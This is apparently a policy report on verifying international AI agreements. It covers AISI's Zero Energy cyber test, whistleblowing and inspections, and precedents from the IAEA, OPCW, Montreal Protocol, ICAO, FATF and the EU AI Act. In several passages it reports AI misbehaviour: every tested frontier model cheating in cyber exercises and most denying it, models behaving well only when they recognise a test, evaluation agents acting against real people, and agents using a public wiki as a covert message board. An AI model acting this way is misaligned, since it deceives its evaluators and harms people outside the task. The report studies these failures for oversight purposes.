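AISI is part of the British government and tests frontier models from several companies, often before their release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest cybersecurity test so far. Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it and did not plant a way in, although it had done so in an easier test that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed in April.

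AISI tested three OpenAI models, which had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) report AISI's figures.

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
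| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The newest model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate could be as low as about 78%, since a model with that rate would get the same result one time in twenty. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is still clear, and it surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

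The test measured what the models can do under favourable conditions. AISI tested them without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public versions. The simulated network was small, had no human defenders and lacked some common protections. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they had no passwords.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its mid-month release, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The results became public on 1 December. OpenAI had already put both Astra models in the highest cyber risk category of its own safety framework, so AISI's findings mainly gave outsiders evidence that did not come from the company.

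In this cross-border test, a British agency examined an American company's models without needing a treaty, but it did need OpenAI's cooperation and a good deal of trust. An inspectorate with American, Chinese and Russian staff would have to decide who could read the records of 23 successful break-ins, some of which used techniques new to AISI. AISI could rely on Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to review its design, but rival states might be unwilling to share that kind of expertise with one another.

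Testers can also cause accidents. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. If an international inspectorate's AI agents escaped into a member state's networks, that state might mistake this for an attack.

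### Why failing a test proves more than passing one

A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, but one that fails may have been given the wrong tools or too little time by its evaluators. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and thought that larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the results.

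Scher accepts that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. If a treaty banned models with a certain dangerous ability, inspectors could therefore prove that a model broke the rule but not that it complied.

The models' behaviour makes test scores harder to interpret. AISI looked for cheating by five leading models during cybersecurity exercises and caught every one of them, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Most of the models did not own up when questioned. Scher adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a model might behave well only during inspections.

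Competent evaluators can also reach different conclusions. Irregular, another outside evaluator, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while the same model successfully attacked AISI's hardened network in every completed run. The targets differed, so both findings may be correct. But governments in a dispute could each cite the result they preferred.

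An international body could help by getting governments to agree on one test before anyone knows the result. The test would not stay useful for long, since Zero Energy took five months to build and was beaten the first time AISI used it. Labs could also train their models to pass a fixed test. MIRI thinks evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed frontier development. In that case, the slowdown would itself become easier to verify.

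### Asking the people who do the work

Staff know things that no instrument can measure, and the easiest way to use their knowledge is to have them sign a declaration. Scher proposes that at least five employees from different divisions of a high-risk organisation regularly sign a statement that it is neither doing nor planning banned research. The proposal is based on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher thinks a highly competent cheat could easily get round such declarations. For example, a government running a secret project could choose signatories who knew nothing about it.

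Interviews are harder to manipulate because inspectors can choose whom to question. If 20 of a lab's 2,000 employees know about a secret project, 100 randomly chosen interviews have about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, though that person still has to tell the truth. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors ask employees to check their government's declarations. An engineer who knows that a cluster was used for training in March can point out that the declaration lists it as serving customers. Doing so takes less courage if the engineer can answer confidentially.

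Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by inspectors. That could be a useful protection for an employee of a private lab, but if the researcher works on a secret state project, the government overseeing the interview would also be the researcher's employer.

Scher puts whistleblowing first among the ways to find secret work because a whistleblower can reveal a project that inspectors did not know existed. The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know about the project. If each staff member independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 staff has an 87% chance of exposure within the year, and one with 20 staff has an 18% chance. Governments can choose loyal staff, so the real chances may be much lower. Automation would reduce them further by letting fewer people do the same work.

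National law can do a lot for someone who reports a private lab. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Congress could create a similar scheme for AI, but an international inspectorate that collected no fines would need its members to fund the rewards.

A government's own hotline is useless when that government is breaking the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a state might block or alter whistleblowers' messages as well as retaliate against them. Employees could instead speak to inspectors in person at a confidential location. Requiring every employee to go would prevent visits from identifying whistleblowers, but that is impractical at companies such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees. Whistleblowers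 may also need to leave the country, and Scher proposes asylum for them and their families, which only another state can offer.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. The Oxford study is more cautious about interviews, and that caution seems justified for small state projects, where there are few people to interview and all of them have a lot to lose.

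### Privacy, espionage and research freedom

Some of these methods would affect people who have nothing to do with AI research. To find models secretly doing research, inspectors might have to screen everything users type and models answer. Because a research project needs relatively few chips, Scher thinks the screening would have to cover virtually all relevant clusters to give much confidence. Labs already screen for uses they prohibit, but customers may object much more strongly if the screening serves foreign governments.

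Scher warns that bad actors could use the methods in his catalogue for political repression and excessive surveillance. A government could cite its treaty obligations to install monitoring software on researchers' computers, then use the software against its critics. Foreign inspectors might be more likely to notice such abuse than domestic officials would be to report it. But the inspectors could not stop it, and some of their own governments might not want to.

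Espionage is a bigger problem for an international body than for a national one. A register of the world's best AI researchers would help both inspectors deciding whom to interview and intelligence services deciding whom to recruit. A lab employee who passes documents to an inspectorate with foreign staff looks much like a spy. A treaty could protect the employee by listing the breaches that staff may report and the evidence they may hand over. Enclaves and automated code review reduce how much inspectors see, but they need more engineering than any other part of the plan.

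Open societies would find restrictions on research the hardest to accept. Scher's list includes official review of research plans before work begins and of results before publication. The United States already does something similar for nuclear weapons designs, which are secret by default under the Atomic Energy Act. But AI research has far more peaceful uses, and reviewers would have to guess where an idea might lead, which Scher admits is inherently difficult. He also mentions a possible rule capping code at 5% of a model's training data, to keep models from automating AI research. The cap would also limit the programming assistants many businesses use.

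*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an agreement that would keep restrictions as narrow as possible and continue to allow safe, specialised AI. But the agreement would stay in force until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades.

How much a treaty needs to restrict research depends on how long it has to last. If better algorithms kept halving the compute needed to reach a given capability each year, governments could offset two years of progress by cutting a limit on training runs to a quarter of its original level, without restricting research. After ten years the limit would have to be about a thousand times lower. A limit that began at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have fallen to about 5 × 10²³, which about 160 H100-class chips could reach in 90 days. A pause of the length Amodei wants could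 therefore work without research bans, but a ten-year halt would probably need them.

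## What earlier international inspection and industry rules achieved

No international inspectorate has examined a frontier lab, so evidence about how one might work must come from other fields. Rival states have let foreign inspectors weigh their uranium and count their missiles. International rules have also changed what chemical companies, airlines and banks do.

Four questions make these cases easier to compare: what the inspectors measured, where they could go, what consequences a breach had, and whether private companies changed anything that they could not have changed alone. It also helps to separate detection (finding out that someone has broken a rule) from enforcement (making them stop or penalizing them), because an inspectorate can be very good at detection even if nobody enforces the rule.

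A handful of well-known cases is not enough to establish a success rate. States tend to sign treaties they already expect to keep, and a breach that nobody discovers looks like compliance. Causes are also hard to separate. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections probably helped, but so did American promises to defend allies and the cost of building a bomb.

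### Counting uranium

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. Each state declares what it has and where. Plant operators record every delivery and shipment, and inspectors weigh containers, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to reveal tampering between visits. The material on site should equal what came in minus what went out.

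The IAEA measures losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 (the kind that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. If the material is nearly ready for use in a weapon, the agency aims to detect a loss of that size within a month.

The method can be very precise. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The other 8 kg contained at most 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity.

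Nuclear inspection takes fewer people than one might expect. IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, equivalent to about 38 people at nuclear sites every day of the year. In 2024 they made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, or just over two per site.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq and found in North Korea

Material accounting works only on material that inspectors know about. Iraq belonged to the NPT in the 1980s, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared research site near Baghdad and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis worked on a secret programme to enrich uranium, some of them in other buildings on the same site. The IAEA learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council ordered the country to let inspectors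 in.

In 1997 the agency's board responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can choose to accept. States that accept it must report more of their activities, including nuclear research and the manufacture of equipment. Inspectors can also visit undeclared places in those states at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium.

By June 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states, according to the IAEA. Inspectors need years to become confident that a state is hiding nothing. The table shows what the IAEA could conclude about the 190 states it checked in 2024.

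| What the IAEA could conclude | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material was in peaceful use | 75 |
| Declared material was in peaceful use, with work on possible undeclared material unfinished | 61 |
| Declared material was in peaceful use, with no Additional Protocol in force | 31 |
| Material at selected sites was in peaceful use or had properly left the system (the five nuclear-weapon states) | 5 |
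| The particular items under inspection were in peaceful use (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 |
| Nothing, because an outdated agreement limits the checks | 15 |

Nearly three decades after the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, inspectors could give their strongest assurance for only 39% of these states. The rest are not necessarily cheating, and many have little or no nuclear industry. An AI inspectorate that counted only declared chips could miss undeclared ones, as the IAEA could miss undeclared nuclear material before 1991.

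In North Korea the inspectors did much better. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. IAEA chemists found from samples that it had done so several times, so it probably had plutonium it hadn't declared. The agency asked to inspect two waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

North Korea took back its notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty before the notice period ended, and a 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production for about eight years. As Finke recounts, North Korea announced its withdrawal again in 2003, blaming hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. Many other parties to the treaty do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, and years of sanctions have not persuaded it to give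 up its weapons.

The inspectors had given other governments 14 years' warning. Those governments used it to secure a long delay, but they could not agree on anything that would stop North Korea permanently. No other state has left the NPT, which suggests that leaving is unattractive even though the penalties are uncertain.

### Iran after the inspectors left

Enforcement against Iran was fairly strong at first. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran did not comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A 2015 deal suspended those sanctions and capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67%.

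As part of that deal, Iran began to apply the Additional Protocol in January 2016. Iran had also applied it voluntarily from 2003 to 2006, according to the IAEA (2025), but never ratified it. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. Inspectors then lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges for enriching uranium, and the IAEA can no longer estimate how many centrifuges Iran has.

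Inspectors could still visit Iran's enrichment plants, where they saw the stock of uranium enriched to 60% grow. Bombs usually need about 90%. If Iran enriched the whole stock further, it would have enough for as many as ten bombs, according to the IAEA's chief, Rafael Grossi, in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors had counted nearly all of the stock. Counting can reveal that uranium is missing, but it does not stop a state from openly building up the means to make bomb material quickly. Preventing that takes a separate limit, which the 2015 deal provided while it lasted.

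On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had not cooperated over undeclared material. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed in September on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. A second war began in February 2026.

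By June 2026 inspectors had access to one of Iran's declared nuclear sites, the Bushehr power plant, and did not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant was. The IAEA could say nothing about the size or location of the uranium stockpile. Satellite photographs showed vehicles regularly coming and going at a tunnel in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most enriched material, but the IAEA could not see what they carried.

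Iran's ambassador told the board that safe access to the sites was "materially impossible" because of the bombing. That is a reasonable objection for the facilities that were hit, but it does not explain why inspectors could not visit the ten declared facilities outside Bushehr that the 2025 attacks left undamaged.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three of its 35 members voted in favour, and China, Russia and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act because China and Russia can veto any resolution. Both already refuse to recognise the UN committee meant to oversee sanctions on Iran, and the committee has stopped its work (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*).

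At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). By mid-November, inspectors had returned only to Bushehr. The agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, and it suggested that inspectors return gradually, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

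Iran has suffered heavily for its nuclear programme, through sanctions and two wars, but the bombing also ended the inspections. Before June 2025 the IAEA knew the size of Iran's stockpile to within a few kilograms, and 17 months later it did not know where any of it was.

Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argues that the IAEA cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on the sites, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The agency's report recalls resolutions by its member states that call such attacks illegal, and Grossi has repeatedly said nobody should attack nuclear facilities. Still, a government asked to declare its data centres may worry that the list could help an enemy choose targets. Satellites can find the largest data centres anyway, so this worry would mostly apply to smaller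 or military ones.

### How the strongest states inspect one another

The nuclear precedent is weakest for the United States and China, the two countries that an AI agreement would have to cover. Both are nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so they decide which of their facilities the IAEA may inspect. The agency has no authority to count their warheads or to search for undeclared material. It has a great deal of experience with states that gave up nuclear weapons but very little with these two.

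When the strongest states wanted to check one another's weapons, they usually did it themselves. Harack and colleagues point out that better ways of verifying missiles, developed late in the Cold War, widened the range of agreements that were politically possible. One result was the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. They checked each other's compliance without an international organisation, and for 13 years each kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories.

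These inspections worked because missiles are large, countable objects and because both sides gave something up. Inspectors could also leave once the job was done. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile. Regular inspections had ended 18 years earlier, so American officials had to rely on their own intelligence.

Later agreements also ended when one side no longer wanted them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, giving up a possible future advantage, but the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2002. The New START treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but Finke notes that it required only three months' notice to withdraw. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging that the United States had broken the treaty, which has since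 expired.

The closest precedent for a limit on training runs may be the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five naval powers agreed to limit the size of their warships and the calibre of the guns. Like a cap on compute, the treaty set numerical limits on technology that did not exist yet. It slowed the building of battleships, but the navies competed to build the best heavy cruisers it allowed. Labs under a compute cap would similarly have good reason to compete on algorithms and data. Some parties also broke the treaty's rules, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

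These agreements suggest that two rivals can inspect each other without a standing body if they have something to count and both want the deal. It is hard to know whether such a body would have made any of the agreements last longer, because in each case a great power decided to leave and no organisation could have made it stay.

### What happened without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat.

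Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they had no right to inspect its facilities. They learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, by which time it had broken the Biological Weapons Convention for about 17 years.

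Inspectors might not have found the Soviet biological weapons programme any sooner. The equipment that makes vaccines can also grow pathogens, and a small sample can quickly become a large stock. When American and British experts visited four of the programme's institutes in 1991, they became convinced that the Soviets were working on weapons, but their hosts continued to deny it. An inspectorate would at least have forced the Soviet government to hide a large programme from regular visitors.

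Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would expose biotechnology companies' secrets without catching violators. Frontier labs could raise both objections to inspections of AI research.

Accusations are very hard to settle without agreed facts. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of breaking the convention, and Russia accuses the United States of breaking it in Ukraine. Russia took its complaint to the Security Council in 2022, as the convention allows, but only Russia and China voted for its proposed investigation. None of the 189 parties has formally withdrawn, but that doesn't show that they all comply, because a state that can break the rules in secret doesn't need to withdraw.

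Even self-reporting can be hard to get. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, countries had to submit new emissions plans by February 2025, with no penalty for being late beyond embarrassment. By September, only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted one, according to Finke.

### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides better evidence about how to inspect private companies than nuclear inspections do, because most nuclear programmes belong to governments. The convention covers thousands of ordinary factories, since many of the chemicals used in plastics, pesticides and medicines can also help to make weapons.

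The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Companies that make, use or trade more than a set amount report it to their government, which passes the figures to the OPCW, the body that implements the convention. Its inspectors then visit some of the plants at a few days' notice or less. They compare records with equipment and stocks, and they may take samples. The company can cover up equipment or documents unrelated to the convention if it finds another way to show that it is complying.

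The OPCW could inspect roughly 5,000 chemical plants in the late 2010s and carried out 241 inspections a year. At that rate, an average plant would be inspected about once every 20 years, although the OPCW visits the most dangerous plants much more often.

No routine inspection is publicly known to have caught a company diverting chemicals to weapons. This could mean that inspections deter cheating, that few companies ever wanted to cheat, or that inspectors missed some cheating. Routine inspections cover only declared plants. For other sites, a member government can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, but none ever has. A government that demanded one and found nothing would look foolish and might provoke a demand to inspect its own factories.

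Any chemical company could have invited inspectors in, but it took the Chemical Weapons Convention to make foreign competitors do the same. Countries still relied on national law to regulate companies day to day. The convention also restricts trade in the more dangerous chemicals with countries outside it. That gave the American chemical industry a reason to lobby for the treaty, because its members would have lost export sales if the Senate had refused to ratify it.

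The convention's greatest achievement was getting member governments to destroy all the stockpiles they declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, most of it Russian and American. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Russia and the United States, though rivals, were giving up a weapon that had become much less useful to armies with good protective equipment and nuclear bombs.

Enforcement was much weaker in Syria, which joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus. Syria surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used chemical weapons again. Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN and OPCW inquiry in 2017. The convention's parties took away Syria's right to vote in the organisation in 2021. By then investigators could identify which air force units had carried out attacks.

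### How DuPont came to support a ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of an international rule that freed companies from competitive pressure. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs.

DuPont opposed CFC regulation for years. It studied substitutes in the 1970s but cut back the research around 1980, because they would cost more and customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were legal. The 1978 US ban on most CFC spray cans had already shown the limits of national law. That use fell, but other uses kept growing and several large producing countries did not follow. By the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

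In 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFCs, probably because it feared another American law that left its European competitors alone. In March 1988, after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning more than expected, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether, which it had refused to do only weeks earlier.

The protocol became stricter as substitutes improved:

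| Agreed in | What rich countries had to do about CFCs |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Freeze use in 1989 and halve it by 1998 |
| 1990 | End it by 2000 |
| 1992 | End it by 1996 |

Poorer countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, and a fund paid their extra costs. The world has now phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the protocol controls.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules stopped the CFC business from moving to countries that had not joined. Parties stopped importing CFCs from those countries in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. A country that stayed out would have had a shrinking market and few suppliers, so joining soon became the better choice even for governments that cared little about ozone. All 198 possible parties eventually joined. In the game where an outside lab takes business from labs under the rule, similar trade limits would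 reduce the outsider's gain.

The treaty was only partly responsible for this. DuPont also faced new science, bad publicity and the threat of American legislation, and it expected to profit from selling substitutes. The treaty made the demand for those substitutes certain and worldwide. DuPont could have stopped selling CFCs at any time, but its customers would have bought them from someone else.

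CFCs mix into the atmosphere, so scientists could detect violations without the violators' cooperation, though detection was slow. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, even though reported production was close to zero. In 2019 researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal producers, and emissions fell again. This breach was much easier to end than a secret state project would have been, because the violators were small companies that their government did not need.

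### Airlines, banks and the power of a bad report

Some international bodies cannot impose penalties but can still affect companies through what they publish. Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization has audited governments' aviation authorities rather than airlines, and it publishes the results. Other governments decide how to respond.

In 2015, ICAO announced that Thailand's regulator had not been certifying airlines properly. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration did its own assessment and downgraded Thailand that December, which barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. Even a very safe Thai airline could not have fixed the regulator by itself. Thailand set up a new regulator, which rechecked its airlines one by one, and ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017.

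The American assessments make it less certain how much ICAO adds, because a country with a large market can inspect foreign regulators and bar the airlines they oversee on its own authority. ICAO's main contribution is a common standard, so airlines do not have to satisfy nearly 200 different sets of rules. Its audits also help countries that cannot afford to send inspectors around the world.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, works in much the same way against money laundering, but without a treaty. Teams of experts from other countries examine a country's laws and how well its government applies them. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list", and the worst go on a "black list". Banks elsewhere then check customers from those countries more closely or refuse their business.

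Pakistan was on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list from June 2018 to October 2022. To get off it, the government had to complete 34 tasks, including prosecuting people who financed terrorism and supervising banks more strictly. A bank that turned away suspicious customers on its own would lose them to less careful banks, but under a common standard most of its competitors have to refuse them too.

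Pressure from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) falls mainly on countries that need foreign banks more than foreign banks need them. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for failing to identify the real owners of companies, but did not put it on the grey list. Congress passed a law on the subject in 2021, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. An AI body that relied on the same method could probably influence many countries that want access to American chips and models, but it would have much less power over the United States or China.

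### How far AI resembles these cases

The table compares frontier AI with three of the problems that international rules have dealt with.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What can outsiders measure?** | Uranium and plutonium | Listed chemicals and the plants that make them | Production, trade and gas in the air | Chips and large training runs, but not ideas |
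| **How fast can a danger grow?** | Usually over years | Over months or years | Over decades | Over months |
| **Who has to comply?** | States with nuclear facilities | States and thousands of plants | A small group of large producers, then their customers | A few labs, mostly in two countries |
| **Military value** | Very high | Limited for modern armies | Almost none | Potentially very high |
| **Substitutes** | Civil nuclear power without weapons | Other weapons, and safer chemicals for some uses | Other gases, at a higher cost | Existing or more specialised models |

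Proposals to count chips are modelled on uranium accounting, but the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes slowly, whereas better algorithms can quickly reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability. Models are harder still to account for, because someone can steal a model's weights by copying them, and an inventory would not reveal the theft as it would if 25 kg of uranium were missing. Harack and colleagues think AI agreements that resemble earlier ones, such as those on sharing civil nuclear technology, are about as easy to verify as their predecessors. Rules about what computers are calculating pose a new problem.

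Speed is a bigger difficulty. Even in 2006, when the great powers agreed about Iran, more than ten months passed between the IAEA board's vote to report it and the first sanctions. The second time, the board took 15 months just to go from finding a breach to reporting it. A lab can complete a frontier training run in four to six months, and the American lead over China is perhaps seven months. If an AI treaty were enforced as slowly as the NPT, decisions would often come after the forbidden model already existed, so governments would have to agree on the response in advance.

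Finke draws a similar lesson from the ozone treaties. In 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them only to research and cooperation. They had time to wait because ozone loss was slow and roughly linear. AI capabilities grow much faster, so Finke would impose restrictions first and let negotiators decide later when to relax them.

The small number of frontier labs is an advantage, since it makes AI more like the CFC industry, where a few companies made most of the product, than like chemical manufacturing. That would change if governments set a low limit on compute. With 20 million H100-class chips in the world, there could be about 6,200 clusters large enough to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in 90 days, nearly five times the number of sites the IAEA visits.

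Military value may be the most important factor in whether states accept international limits. States gave up CFCs easily because no army depended on them, and they gave up chemical weapons after those had lost much of their use. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have kept their nuclear weapons, and most of the treaties that limited them have ended. The history of arms control is discouraging if governments come to see frontier AI mainly as a source of military power, but there is more room for agreement if they see it mainly as a danger to themselves. Finke argues that states accepted the IAEA's unprecedented inspections because they believed nuclear war would be an unacceptable disaster.

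Labs are also in a worse position than DuPont was. DuPont could sell substitutes that customers had to buy once CFCs became illegal, and it might even earn more from them than it had from CFCs. A lab under a limit could still earn a good deal by selling its existing models and developing safer or more specialised ones. But investors have put in money because they expect much more capable models, and nothing a lab could sell under the limit would fully replace those.

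## What existing international bodies have done about frontier AI

The European Commission, the executive of the 27-country European Union, can fine a company, unlike the IAEA and the OPCW, which report to governments. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to test a frontier model and order its developer to withdraw it from the European market. The other international bodies that deal with frontier AI can publish, advise and hold meetings, but none can order a lab to do anything.

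### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold.

Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these duties.

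A voluntary code of practice shows labs one way to comply with the law. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still obey the law, whereas a lab that stays out of a purely voluntary accord is not bound by any of its terms.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Commission's four main powers. The last column of the table shows how far the Commission had used them by early December 2026.

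| Article | Power | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| **91** | Request documents and information | Several rounds of requests |
| **92** | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
| **93** | Order a lab to reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| **101** | Fine a lab up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission can also fine a lab up to 3% of its annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue, for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. A lab that expected to lose more than that by delaying a model might prefer to risk the fine, but an order to stop selling in Europe could cost it much more.

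Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can demand access to everything an employee can see, including a model's weights and source code, and can make the lab switch off logs that would reveal what they looked at. Neither METR at Anthropic nor Apollo Research at OpenAI has access this broad.

The Commission also chooses the evaluators. It must consider any contracts they had with the lab in the previous 12 months, so Anthropic's payments to a firm like Accenture would count against that firm. The lab can object to an evaluator but cannot veto one. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence suggests at first sight that the lab has broken the Act.

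These rules would fix several weaknesses in the evaluations that labs arrange for themselves, but no lab has yet had to undergo an evaluation under the rules.

### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, made its first requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and monitoring. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

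Some of the companies were Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). No American law on its own, and none of the labs' voluntary agreements, has put American and Chinese developers under the same regulator, but the EU can when both want European customers.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Late August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information |
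| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board |
| 10 September | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman says it could restrict or recall models in extreme cases |
| 9 October | The AI Act's scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
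| Mid-October | Euronews reports that the AI Office has sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends both labs more specific questions about the summer's incidents |
| 24 November | The Commission receives their replies |
| December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings are likely that month or in January |

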